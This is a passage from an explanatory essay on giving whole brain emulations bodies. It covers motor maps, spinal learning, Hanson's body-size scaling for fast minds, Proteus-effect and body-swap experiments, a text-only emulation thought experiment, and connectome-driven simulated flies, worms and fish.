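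Engineers could also use the commands for the phantom limbs to move parts of the snake. Commands for the left arm might turn its head, for example, as wrist movements steered the third arm in Won and Bailenson's experiment. The person would have to relearn some movements, but would at least get a response when they tried to use an arm. The body simulator could instead include a complete set of human limbs that only the emulated person could feel. That would probably be more comfortable, but it wouldn't help them move like a snake, and what they saw would conflict with what they felt.

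Small changes of shape should be much easier. With a taller body, a missing finger or slightly longer arms, nearly every area of the map would still have something to control. Many people who use an artificial arm feel the phantom hand inside it, which suggests that a replacement part can take over an existing place on the map even if it looks and moves rather differently.

### The learning that a brain scan would leave behind

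Even an exact copy of the original body could be hard to move at first, because part of a person's skill is stored in the spinal cord. In the 1980s, Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues rewarded monkeys over several weeks for making a simple leg reflex stronger or weaker. They then anaesthetised the monkeys and cut the cord above the neurons that produce the reflex. The change in the reflex remained, so the cord must have stored at least some of what the monkeys had learned.

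The spinal cord can also learn more complex tasks. In the 1990s Reggie Edgerton's group trained cats whose spinal cords had been cut, so that the brain could no longer control the hind legs. Cats trained to step on a treadmill became good at stepping, while those trained only to stand stood well but stepped poorly.

A scan of the brain alone would lose all such learning. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation with a standard spinal cord might face months of near-paralysis, like a patient in rehabilitation after an injury. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since a standard cord would be healthy and the patient's is damaged. It could also be too optimistic, because the patient's surviving fibres still lead to the neurons they have always controlled, whereas engineers would have to guess where each of the brain's fibres should connect to someone else's cord.

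Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect the delay to threaten personal identity, because people with spinal injuries remain themselves. They worry more that the delay would make early emulations less useful and slow research with emulated animals, since a mouse that can't move is hard to test. They raise a similar concern about the retina and about the clusters of nerve cells outside the brain that help control the organs.

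The easiest remedy is to scan the spinal cord too, which would add little work. If the cord is missing or damaged, engineers could have one emulation complete the months of practice, save the result, and start all later copies of that person from there. Neither remedy would provide a snake's movements, because a human cord has circuits for legs but, as Linssen and Lemmens noted, none for slithering.

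### Does a faster mind need a smaller body?

A body can also be too slow for an emulation. A mind running 16 times faster than a living brain might control a robot of normal human size. If the robot's arm took 50 milliseconds to start moving, the delay would seem to last 800 milliseconds, longer than the longest delay that Ismail and Shimada tested. A half-second reach for a cup would seem to take eight seconds.

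In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) argues that the most natural robot body for a fast emulation is smaller in proportion to its speed. A mind running 16 times faster would suit a body about 16 times shorter, or 11 centimetres for someone who was 1.8 metres tall. At 1,000 times natural speed, the body would be about 2 millimetres tall.

Hanson had already used this rule in 1992, and assumed that the small body would have the same proportions and similar materials. The rule then follows from how strength and weight change with size. Let L be the body's length compared with the original. A muscle's force depends on the area of its cross-section, so it changes with L². The muscle pulls on a bone at some distance from the joint, and this distance changes with L. The limb's resistance to turning depends on its mass, which changes with L³, multiplied by the square of its length:

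turning force ∝ L² × L = L³

resistance to turning ∝ L³ × L² = L⁵

time to swing through a given angle ∝ √(L⁵ / L³) = L

If L is 1/16, the limb completes the same swing in a sixteenth of the time, so it will seem to move at normal speed to a mind 16 times faster.

Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, derive the same result for a limb that muscles swing horizontally. But they show that when gravity drives the movement, as when an animal falls over or a hanging leg swings freely, the time it takes increases with the square root of leg length. They also simulated movements using measurements from real mammals, whose proportions vary with size. The time to reposition a leg increased with body mass to the power 0.28, and the time to recover from a push with body mass to the power 0.35. If mass increases with the cube of length, these correspond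 to length to the powers 0.84 and 1.05.

For a body 16 times shorter, the four rules give these results:

| Movement | Real time, compared with a full-size body | How long it seems to a mind 16 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a limb, simple theory | 1/16 | The usual time |
| Repositioning a leg, mammal data | About 1/10 | About 1.6 times as long |
| Recovering from a push, mammal data | About 1/18 | Slightly less than usual |
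| Falling over | 1/4 | 4 times as long |

Hanson's rule therefore approximates muscle-driven movements fairly well, but anything that depends on gravity poorly. To the emulated person, gravity would seem only a sixteenth as strong as usual, weaker than on the Moon. They would have plenty of time to catch themselves when they fell, but they could not walk normally. Walking depends on gravity to bring the body back down after each step, so the fastest possible walk would seem only a quarter as fast as before. To go faster, they would have to run or hop.

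Wind would also feel stronger. The force of a breeze depends on the area it hits, so it would fall with L² while the person's weight fell with L³. Relative to their weight, the same breeze would push 16 times harder. Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger to an emulation in a tiny body. A person in a shrunken robot could therefore keep their timing for reaching and gesturing, but would need to relearn how to walk, pour a drink or stand outdoors.

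Response delays are another complication in animals, but probably not in robots, which could use wires and motors much faster than nerves and muscles. *Scale Effects between Body Size and Limb Design in Quadrupedal Mammals* notes that signals travel along nerves at nearly the same speed in large and small mammals. Signals therefore take less time to cross a smaller body, but delays at synapses and in muscles need not shrink. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues use an estimate in which the total delay scales with mass to the power 0.21, so an animal 16 times shorter would respond only about six times faster.

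The computer's location also matters, because a body that carries its own computer must be large enough to hold it. The original calculation, in *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson, 1992), placed the whole emulator inside the robot's skull and used estimates for future molecular computers. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ bits of memory, the smallest body that can hold it would be 6.8 millimetres tall and move 266 times faster than a human. With 100 times as much memory, the highest estimate Hanson considered, the body would be about 32 millimetres tall and move 57 times faster than a human. Heat was another difficulty, since the processors in the smaller body would give off 56 watts at full speed.

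Moving the computer out of the body solves the problems of space and heat but delays the signals between them. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times natural speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes 0.1 milliseconds to go that far and back, which would seem like 100 milliseconds to the emulations. The same distance would work for controlling a robot, provided the rest of the equipment added less than about 0.1 milliseconds.

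A simulated body avoids this problem because the body and environment simulators can run at the same speed as the brain emulator. A person who thinks 16 times faster can therefore keep their old height and walk, under ordinary gravity. They would need a tiny body only if they wanted to work with physical objects at their own speed.

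## Would living in a different body change a person's character?

An emulated person's character might change even after they have learned to control an unfamiliar body. Character here means the fairly stable part of how a person behaves, such as how outgoing, patient or honest they are, and excludes passing moods. Someone who was timid at 1.6 metres tall might be bolder at 1.9 metres, and someone who no longer needs to eat might stop inviting friends to dinner.

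A new body could change character through self-image, practice or treatment by other people. Self-image matters if people behave the way they think someone with their body would behave. Practice matters because a body makes some activities easy and others impossible, and people get better at what they do every day. Treatment matters because others respond to how a person looks and sounds, and the person then responds to them. (Hormones and other signals from inside the body can also affect behaviour, even if nobody knows what the body looks like.)

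Most of the evidence is about self-image, because researchers can change someone's appearance in virtual reality in seconds. Practice takes weeks or months to have much effect, and few people will volunteer to live in another body for that long.

### Behaving like the body in the mirror

In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave 32 students virtual bodies with attractive or unattractive faces, which the students saw in a virtual mirror. Each student then met a stranger who was secretly working for the researchers. Students given attractive faces walked to within about one metre of the stranger on average, while those given unattractive faces stopped about 1.7 metres away. The attractive group also revealed more about themselves.

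In a second experiment, 50 students had avatars (virtual bodies) that were 10 centimetres taller than the stranger's, 10 centimetres shorter or the same height. They bargained with the stranger over how to split an imaginary $100. When the stranger proposed to keep $75, 72 per cent of the students with shorter avatars accepted, compared with 31 per cent of those with avatars of equal height and 38 per cent of those with taller ones. Having a shorter avatar seems to have made people more likely to accept the offer, but having a taller one did not make them more likely to refuse it.

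The stranger could not see which face or height each student had, so different treatment can't explain these results. Yee and Bailenson called the phenomenon the Proteus effect, after a Greek god who could change shape. *The proteus effect* (Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut, 2009) found that people who had just used a taller avatar also bargained harder face to face.

Yee and Bailenson explained the effect with the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing themselves, as an outsider would. Someone who sees a tall, confident-looking figure in the mirror may conclude that they are confident. Other researchers think the avatar brings a stereotype to mind, as a photograph of a tall person might. The difference matters for an emulation because a person might stop noticing their new body after a few weeks, and it would then bring few stereotypes to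 mind. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* reports that very few researchers have tested these explanations against each other.

The same review cites two meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of many experiments. They put the average size of the effect at r = 0.24, where r is a correlation that would be 0 if avatars made no difference and 1 if they determined behaviour completely. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula converts this into a difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for how much people vary):

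d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.48 / 0.97 ≈ 0.49

If we randomly picked one person with a tall avatar and one with a short avatar, the person with the tall avatar would bargain harder about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if height had no effect. Differences between people would depend much more on their existing personalities than on the height of their avatars.

The true effect may be smaller, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. For one of the meta-analyses, which covered 46 experiments, the team asked 28 researchers for unpublished results and got only four more papers. Some attempts to repeat earlier findings have also failed. Studies had suggested that people with athletic avatars have lower heart rates and feel less tired during exercise, but *The Absence of Athletic Avatars' Effects on Physiological and Perceptual Responses*, by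 Kocur, Mayer and colleagues, did not find these effects when 32 people cycled in virtual reality.

### Adults in a child's body

In *Illusory ownership of a virtual child body causes overestimation of object sizes* (2013), Banakou, Groten and Slater put each of 30 adults in two virtual bodies, a week apart. Both bodies were 91.5 centimetres tall, but one had a four-year-old's proportions and the other an adult's. Participants held out their hands to show how wide they thought virtual cubes were. They overestimated the widths in both bodies, but more so in the child's. In a timed sorting task, they were also quicker to associate themselves with pictures of children when they had the child's body.

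The researchers then repeated the experiment with 16 other people whose virtual bodies did not move when they did. These people did not feel that the bodies were theirs, and it no longer made any difference whether they had the child's body or the small adult's. So people apparently had to feel that the child's body was their own, not just see it, for the effect to occur.

In *A registered replication study on body-ownership, perceptions, and attitudes* (2024), Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson objected that the experiment had too few participants and did not check whether they had guessed what the researchers expected. An adult in a toddler's body could easily guess, much as Orne and Scheibe's volunteers did when they saw a panic button. Iarygina and colleagues planned a much larger version to address these problems.

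Even if the result holds, people can associate themselves with childhood slightly faster without becoming childish. An emulated adult in a small body might misjudge the size of furniture at first, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to lose an adult's patience or judgement.

### Racial bias in a different body

Many of these experiments measure racial bias with the implicit association test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can. White people get a higher bias score if they sort faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. In 2013 Tabitha Peck and colleagues found that White people's scores fell after about 12 minutes in a Black virtual body. According to *Action Sounds Informing Own Body Perception Influence Gender Identity and Social Cognition*, the usual explanation is that people come to identify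 with their new body's group and then extend their good opinion of themselves to that group.

Later results are mixed. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* found a similar drop when people used the virtual body in a neutral setting. *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* found no change in scores, although the White participants felt strongly that the Black virtual bodies were their own. *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement* describes an early experiment by Victoria Groom and colleagues in which people showed more bias after using a Black avatar. That experiment took place in a virtual job interview, where people may have felt stressed and expected discrimination.

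Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, tested whether the setting could explain the conflict. They had 92 White women stand at a virtual crossroads for three minutes, in a White or a Black body, while a crowd of White people walked past. The crowd ignored them, smiled and nodded, or scowled and turned away.

The test gives scores from −2 to 2, and the women had averaged 0.50 about a week earlier. After the researchers adjusted for those earlier scores, women in Black bodies scored about 0.20 lower than women in White bodies when the crowd ignored them. When the crowd was friendly, the Black-body group's scores were lower still. When the crowd was hostile, the two groups scored about the same, so how others treated the women mattered at least as much as their skin colour.

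The hostile crowd also affected how the women felt about their virtual bodies. On a scale from −3 to 3, women in White bodies rated their feeling of ownership at 0.31 when the crowd was hostile, while the other five groups averaged between 1.15 and 1.59. Banakou and colleagues suggest that the women distanced themselves from the body because others treated it in a way they did not expect. If so, an emulated person could reject a well-made body because people were unkind to it.

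These results are weak evidence about character. The women's answers to direct questions about race barely changed in any group, and their first score on the timed test poorly predicted their second, even though most spent only minutes in virtual reality in between. Effects on other prejudices may also be harder to produce. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* lists an experiment with 96 people in which men who played a game as a female scientist showed no less bias about women in science than men who played as a male scientist.

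### Swapping bodies with a friend

In 2020, Pawel Tacikowski, Marieke Weijs and Henrik Ehrsson published the most direct test of whether a new body affects personality. *Bodily disownership is associated with self-concept fragmentation* (Tacikowski and Ehrsson, 2025) describes the method. The researchers recruited 33 pairs of friends and asked each person to rate how well 120 words, such as "cheerful", described the other. The friends then lay on beds, wearing headsets that showed either their own body or their friend's as if they were looking down at it.

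As in Petkova and Ehrsson's mannequin experiment, matching strokes on both bodies made people feel that their friend's body was their own, but strokes that appeared in the headset three seconds late did not. Throughout, the friends rated themselves on the same words they had used to rate each other. During the illusion, their self-ratings moved closer to the ratings they had given their friend.

Karolinska Institutet (2020), where the researchers worked, quotes Ehrsson's conclusion that "our body perception dynamically shapes our self-concept". That is a fair summary, but a self-concept is what someone believes about their own personality. The researchers did not test whether a shy person with an outgoing friend's body talked more to strangers, or ask anyone who knew the volunteers whether they seemed different. The shift also happened while the volunteers were looking at a friend they had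 just described using the same words, which would have made that friend's traits easy to think of.

The illusion also affected memory. At the end, the volunteers had to pick out from a longer list the words they had already heard. *Perceptual illusion of body-ownership within an immersive realistic environment enhances memory accuracy* reports that people were worse at recognising words they had rated while they seemed to have their friend's body, but less so if their view of themselves had moved towards their friend. An emulated person might therefore remember their new life better if they let their self-image adapt to their new body, though an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show whether this would continue for months.

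In 2025 Tacikowski and Ehrsson reanalyzed the same data to see what happened when people felt detached from their own bodies. Late strokes on a person's own body produced this feeling. They grouped the words that each person had rated similarly and measured how far apart the groups were. The groups were further apart when people felt detached, which they interpret as a more fragmented view of oneself. But people who felt more detached did not have more fragmented ratings, so the link between detachment and fragmentation is uncertain.

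### What other people see

How other people treat someone can change how that person behaves, even if the person doesn't know the reason for the treatment. In 1977 Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid had male students talk by telephone to women they had never met. The researchers gave each man a photograph that supposedly showed the woman, but they had chosen an attractive or unattractive one at random. The women did not know about the photographs. Judges who heard recordings of only the women's side of the conversations rated women as friendlier and more sociable if the man had believed he was talking to someone attractive.

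If an emulated person's simulated face were slightly stiff, the people they met each day might find them cold and be less warm in return, and the emulated person might then become colder. Nobody has followed this process for long enough to know whether it would change someone's character or only how they behave with particular people.

In a virtual world, software could show an emulated person one body in the mirror and show everyone else a different one, as in Yee and Bailenson's experiments. A person who felt at home only in their old body could keep seeing it while colleagues saw another. But they might be puzzled by how people reacted to them.

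Linssen and Lemmens point out that social life limits the choice of body, because people use their bodies to communicate and need some shared conventions. A person with no face could not smile at a friend, and a signal that only bats can hear would be useless to humans. People can also become attached to a virtual likeness of themselves. Linssen and Lemmens mention an experiment in which researchers told volunteers that a university would store avatars that looked like them for future generations. When the volunteers learned that this was untrue, they were so angry that the researchers stopped the study.

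### What a body allows someone to practise

Practice can change an adult brain within months. In 2004 Bogdan Draganski and colleagues scanned people before and after three months of learning to juggle. Two areas involved in seeing movement had grown, and they shrank after three months without juggling. So an emulated person whose body could not juggle, play the piano or cook might gradually lose the brain changes that came from doing those things.

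It is much less clear that losing an activity changes someone's personality. In 2018 Yannick Stephan and colleagues reported on three groups of adults who had answered personality questionnaires twice, about 20 years apart. Those who were physically inactive at the start became less conscientious, outgoing, agreeable and open to new experiences than those who were active. The differences were small, and poor health could have caused both the inactivity and the change in personality. If activity itself was responsible, an emulated person with a body they could exercise would have an advantage over one without.

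A new body could also change someone's habits. A person who could fly might stop planning journeys, and a person who never felt tired might work through the night and see less of their family. Linssen and Lemmens warn that a body that is hard to use could feel confining, and that new ways of sensing and acting require training. They do not expect people to install skills ready-made, because skills depend on connections throughout the brain. So whether someone became frustrated or adventurous in a new body might depend on how much time they had to practise.

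### Do the changes last?

Most of the experiments last less than an hour, and researchers usually measure the effects straight away. In *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016) ran two experiments with 90 women in total, and found that White women who had used a Black virtual body still had lower scores for racial bias at least a week later. This is the best sign that a short time in another body can have an effect that continues afterwards, but a week is much shorter than an emulation's life.

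A simple model shows why short experiments are a poor guide to what would happen over years. Let c be how far a trait has moved from where it started, a the push that the new body gives it each day, and b the fraction of the change that fades each day:

new c = (1 − b) × c + a

The change stops growing when the amount that fades each day equals the daily push. At that point, the total change is the daily push divided by the fraction that fades each day. Suppose a new body pushes a person's extraversion up by 0.02 standard deviations a day. If a tenth of the change fades each day, extraversion will never rise by more than 0.2 standard deviations, which friends would probably not notice. If only a hundredth fades, it will rise by almost 2 standard deviations in a year, enough to make an average person one of the most outgoing people in town. The first day would look the same in both cases,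 so an hour-long experiment can estimate the push but not the fading. The push may also weaken as the new body becomes familiar.

People have spent longer in virtual reality, though not to live in a different body. In 2014 Frank Steinicke and Gerd Bruder reported on one person who spent 24 hours in a headset, with a ten-minute break every two hours. Several times this person was unsure whether they were in the virtual world or the real one, and mixed up events from the two.

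In 2022 Verena Biener and colleagues compared a 40-hour week of office work in a VR headset with a week at an ordinary desk. Two people quit on the first day. The 16 who finished reported about 42 per cent more frustration, 19 per cent more anxiety and considerably more eye strain in the headset, though they seemed to get used to it a little over the week. Much of this discomfort probably came from wearing a heavy device with a blurry picture. A body simulator would not have those faults, but it could have others that were just as tiring.

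Virtual reality can also make the real world feel less real. In 2010 Frederick Aardema and colleagues found that 30 people felt more detached from themselves and their surroundings after a session in virtual reality than before it. Carina Peckmann and colleagues reported in 2022 that such feelings increased right after people played a game in a headset, but were short-lived. An emulated person who stayed in one simulated world would not have to keep switching between worlds. Someone who changed bodies several times a day might feel unreal more often, but nobody has tested what years of that would do.

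### Two copies of one person after a year

Suppose engineers scan a sociable woman of 40 who edits books and likes to swim, then start two emulations from the scan. One has a human-like simulated body in a simulated town. The other communicates only by text, which she sees as letters in an otherwise blank field of view, and software turns the words she tries to say into messages. Both have normal body chemistry, run at natural speed, keep the same job and write to the same friends.

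Any two copies of an emulated brain would drift apart somewhat, so engineers would need to run several embodied copies and several text-only copies to find out how much difference the missing body made. If two embodied copies typically drifted apart by 0.2 standard deviations on a personality questionnaire, the same gap between an embodied copy and a text-only copy would not be evidence that the missing body had an effect.

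The text-only copy might well become ill before her character had time to change. After a week or two of monotonous light and noise, volunteers in Manitoba thought less clearly and had trouble getting back to work, and she would have much less to sense than they did. Friends might describe her as withdrawn or indifferent when she was unwell. The prediction that she would become ill has better support than any about her character, though the comparison is imperfect because the volunteers, unlike her, could not spend their days writing to friends.

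If the copy without a body stayed well, her self-image might still become less settled. Locked-in patients who accepted their changed bodies were more likely to feel like the same person, and she would have no body to accept. Tacikowski and Ehrsson's results are weak evidence that she might also describe herself less consistently. If Bem was right that people infer their own attitudes from their behavior, she would have to judge herself by what she wrote, and might come to think of herself as the witty or formal person in her messages, though this is conjecture. The embodied copy could see her familiar face in the mirror and would have less reason to revise her opinion of herself.

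Practice would probably make the two copies differ more. The embodied copy could swim, cook and walk around town, while the text-only copy would spend all her waking hours reading, writing and thinking. The text-only copy might become a better editor, but she would be out of practice at swimming and might find it harder to picture faces and places, as John Hull did after he went blind. There is good evidence that unused skills decline, and some evidence that people lose mental images of things they no longer see. She might also become less adventurous or lose interest in other people's physical lives, but this is conjecture.

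Friends would also treat the text-only copy differently from her twin. In 2005 Justin Kruger and colleagues asked students to send each other sarcastic and serious remarks. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78 per cent of the time. Partners who heard the remarks were right 73 per cent of the time, but those who read them in emails were right only 56 per cent, barely better than guessing. Friends would misunderstand the text-only copy's jokes more often than her twin's, and she might stop making them.

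Text might also comfort her less. In 2012 Leslie Seltzer and colleagues gave 68 girls a stressful task and then let some of them contact their mothers. Girls who talked to their mothers in person or by telephone had lower cortisol afterwards, but those who exchanged typed messages had about as much cortisol as girls who had no contact. The girls were 12 at most, so an adult who is used to writing might benefit more.

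Communicating only by text could also have benefits. In 2001 Adam Joinson found that pairs of students told each other more about themselves when they typed than when they met face to face. The text-only copy might have franker conversations than her twin, and strangers could not judge her by her age or looks. A shy person might prefer that life for a while, but this woman was sociable and used to seeing people's faces.

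At the end of the year, the engineers could give the text-only copy the same body and town as her twin. If the two became alike again within a few weeks, most of the difference would have come from her circumstances. If she still avoided company a year later, her character would have changed. Existing evidence doesn't show which is more likely, because no healthy adult has lived with text as their only contact with the world and then returned to an ordinary life.

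### What Hanson and Sandberg expect

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to live and work in comfortable virtual worlds, with attractive bodies that need never feel hunger or severe pain. He thinks good virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running a brain, so few people would have a reason to limit an emulation to text. He also expects emulations to remain very human in their psychology, because people will be able to copy minds but won't know how to redesign them.

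In an essay on what he calls morphological freedom, Sandberg argues that people should be allowed to alter their bodies as they wish, partly because doing so lets them express and develop who they are. On this view, a person who became bolder in a new body might have got what they wanted. But he and Bostrom accept that humans may need convincing surroundings to stay mentally well, which is a reason to worry about the text-only copy. Sandberg also warns, in a passage that Linssen and Lemmens quote, that anybody with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation. Someone else could therefore choose the emulation's body, along with any changes in character that came with it.

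Hanson's prediction depends heavily on competition. He expects most emulations to be copies of perhaps fewer than a thousand people, whom employers would choose because they worked unusually well in that world. Employers would make few copies of anyone who became strange or miserable in a virtual body. Emulations might therefore seem little affected by their new bodies, even if most people would have changed a great deal.

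## What have simulated animals with virtual bodies shown?

Nobody can yet run two emulations of the same person, one with a body and one without, so the closest experiments use animals. Researchers have connected simplified models of animal nervous systems to virtual bodies. They have gone furthest with the fruit fly because they have a complete map of its brain's wiring (a connectome). A simulated fly with a virtual body made the news in March 2026, but a model without a body had already shown much of what the simulated brain could do.

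### A fly's brain with no body

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain and about 50 million connections between them. They modelled every neuron as the same simple unit that adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge, and sends a signal called a spike if its voltage gets high enough.

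Let v be a neuron's voltage above its resting level, in millivolts, and g the input still acting on it. Between spikes:

change in v per millisecond = (g − v) / 20

change in g per millisecond = −g / 5

When a connected neuron spikes, g rises by 0.275 for every synapse between the two, or falls by that amount if the connected neuron is inhibitory. If v reaches 7, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets. Under these equations, one incoming spike raises v by at most about 0.043 per synapse. A spike would have to arrive through roughly 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron usually fires only when several others do. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 and took the rest from the connectome and earlier research.

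The researchers then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. In every run, this activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 became active in only one run out of 100. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to salt would suppress feeding. When the researchers activated those neurons with light in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often in response to a weak sugar solution. In a separate test, switching on the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons activated the neurons that make real flies groom their antennae.

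Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were right. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. For 106 of the predictions, they activated one type of neuron at a time in real flies to see whether the proboscis extended. The model was right about 101 types, but only 14 of the 106 had any effect, so always guessing "no effect" would have been right for 92. The model was right on 84 per cent of the other predictions.

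Some of the model's mistakes arose because its neurons stay silent until something activates them, whereas real neurons often fire without any obvious stimulus. Activating an inhibitory neuron in the model therefore has no effect unless the researchers have also activated the neurons it inhibits. The model also doesn't simulate hunger, so its response to sugar doesn't change with feeding.

### What Eon added

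On 8 March 2026, the chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had put this brain model in a body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the result. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more cautious account.

In Eon's video, the simulated fly follows invisible taste cues towards food drawn as slices of banana. Virtual dust builds up on it, so it stops to groom, then walks on and eats. Its brain combines Shiu and colleagues' model, which Eon describes as having about 140,000 neurons, with a separate model of the visual system. Its body is NeuroMechFly, which other researchers built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator that calculates forces and contact with the ground.

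Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons, and the software calculates how the brain responds. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and simulates the body's movement for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again. This setup is a small version of the three-part system that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed. Eon concedes that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so it would complete three wingbeats between updates.

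The brain model sends the body only high-level commands. Two types of descending neuron steer the fly, another sets its forward speed, and others start grooming. Separate controllers, which learned by imitating real flies, then work out how to move each joint. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The fly's gait is therefore poor evidence about its brain, because the controllers could move the legs just as smoothly if the brain model steered badly.

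Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, and Eon uses only a handful. Its engineers set by hand how strongly a stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how far a given amount of brain activity turns the body. They call the visual signals somewhat "decorative" because these reach the brain model but have little effect on what the simulated fly does. When the engineers activate neurons that detect an approaching object, escape neurons in the model also become active, but the engineers have not yet given the body a way to flee. The simulation also largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

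Shiu and colleagues' model had already linked sugar to feeding and touch on the antennae to grooming. With a body, the simulated fly could do one after the other, and its own movement determined what it tasted next. This closed loop was an advance over the earlier model, which had none. But Eon did not test whether the body made the brain model behave more like a living brain. It did not report how closely the fly's path and timing matched a real fly's, or whether a fly with shuffled wiring would have done worse.

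The 91 per cent in Andregg's announcement appears to be the accuracy of predictions from Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model, which had no body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, an extract from a co-founder's announcement, gives 95 per cent for the same model. That figure may come from the proboscis experiment, since 101 out of 106 is 95 per cent. Neither figure measures the virtual fly's behaviour.

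### Did Eon train its fly to walk?

Press reports give different impressions of whether Eon used machine learning. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a higher score. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives nearly the opposite impression, contrasting Eon with earlier projects that relied on machine learning "instead of actual brain data".

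Eon's own account falls between the two. Eon says its engineers set the links between brain and body by hand, and it mentions reinforcement learning only as an alternative. But the walking did come from machine learning, because Eon used slightly modified versions of existing controllers that had learned to imitate flies. The Decoder also reported that Eon released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders could not check the details.

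The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. If Eon's description is accurate, this is probably true of walking, since almost any activity in the forward-speed neurons would make the legs move. A random network would be much less likely to make the fly groom when dust touched its antennae. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, accepted that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

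### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington released a virtual fly whose body was connected to a model of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026, *The digital sphinx*). The body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and trunk and how those angles were changing. The group mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.

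On the output side, the researchers used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. They trained it to match recordings of real flies walking and left the worm's wiring unchanged.

The resulting creature walked very much like a fly. But worms have no legs, and a fly controls its legs with more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues therefore call their model scientifically meaningless. They argue that the artificial network did all the learning and the worm's wiring only gave it a rich enough supply of changing signals.

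The same thing could happen with an emulated person. If engineers trained an interface on old videos of the original person to make the simulated body move in the same way, the body might have the right walk and gestures even if the brain emulation was badly wrong. The interface could also hide illness. If the emulated person became depressed and moved more slowly, the interface might speed their walk back up, and friends would lose one sign that something was wrong.

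Reviewers for the journal eLife accepted the paper's basic point but wanted more tests. Brunton and colleagues had said that a randomly connected network would do just as well as the worm's, but they had not tried one. A worm's wriggling and a fly's stepping are both rhythmic, so the worm's wiring might have helped. One reviewer also doubted that the method would work as well for behaviours such as navigating by sight, and asked how the researchers could have found out that the brain was wrong if they had not already known.

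### Does the right wiring help?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, tested how scrambling a fly's connectome changes its control of a virtual fly body. They trained a model with the fly's wiring to copy an ordinary artificial network that could already make the body walk, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They trained three other controllers the same way: one with the fly's connections shuffled so that each neuron kept the same number of inputs and outputs, a completely random network of the same size, and an ordinary artificial network.

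The table gives the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees, at a walking speed of 3 centimetres a second.

| Controller | Walking straight | Sharpest turn compared |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled fly wiring | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| Random network | 11.3 | 125.4 |

The real wiring was best at both tasks and learned fastest. This counts against the idea that any network would do equally well, at least in this set-up. But the shuffled wiring was only about two degrees worse on a straight walk, so someone watching videos of the two flies might not be able to tell which had the real connectome.

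Even the fly with the real wiring was far from an emulation. Software compressed all the fly's sensations into 32 numbers and sent the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so neurons for smell received the same information as neurons for touch. Training also adjusted the properties of each neuron, and another artificial network turned the brain's output into movement. Jin and colleagues present the model mainly as a good way to design controllers, which doesn't require it to work as a fly does.

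### A worm, a fish and a rat

Models of other animals give a better idea of what a body contributes. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which combines detailed models of 136 of the roundworm's neurons with a soft body that has 96 muscles. The simulated worm moved towards virtual food in a zigzag, as real worms do. Each bend changed how strongly it sensed the food, which affected the next bend. The researchers could also alter the nervous system and see how its activity and the worm's movement changed.

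In 2025 Xiangxiao Liu and colleagues described a simulated zebrafish larva. Real larvae swim along with a moving scene, which keeps a current from carrying them away, and the simulated fish did this too. By altering its lens and the wiring of its retina while leaving the rest of it unchanged, the researchers worked out why fish respond most strongly to movement below and behind them. When they showed the simulated fish new patterns, its neurons responded in ways that nobody had reported, and the researchers then found the same types of response in living fish.

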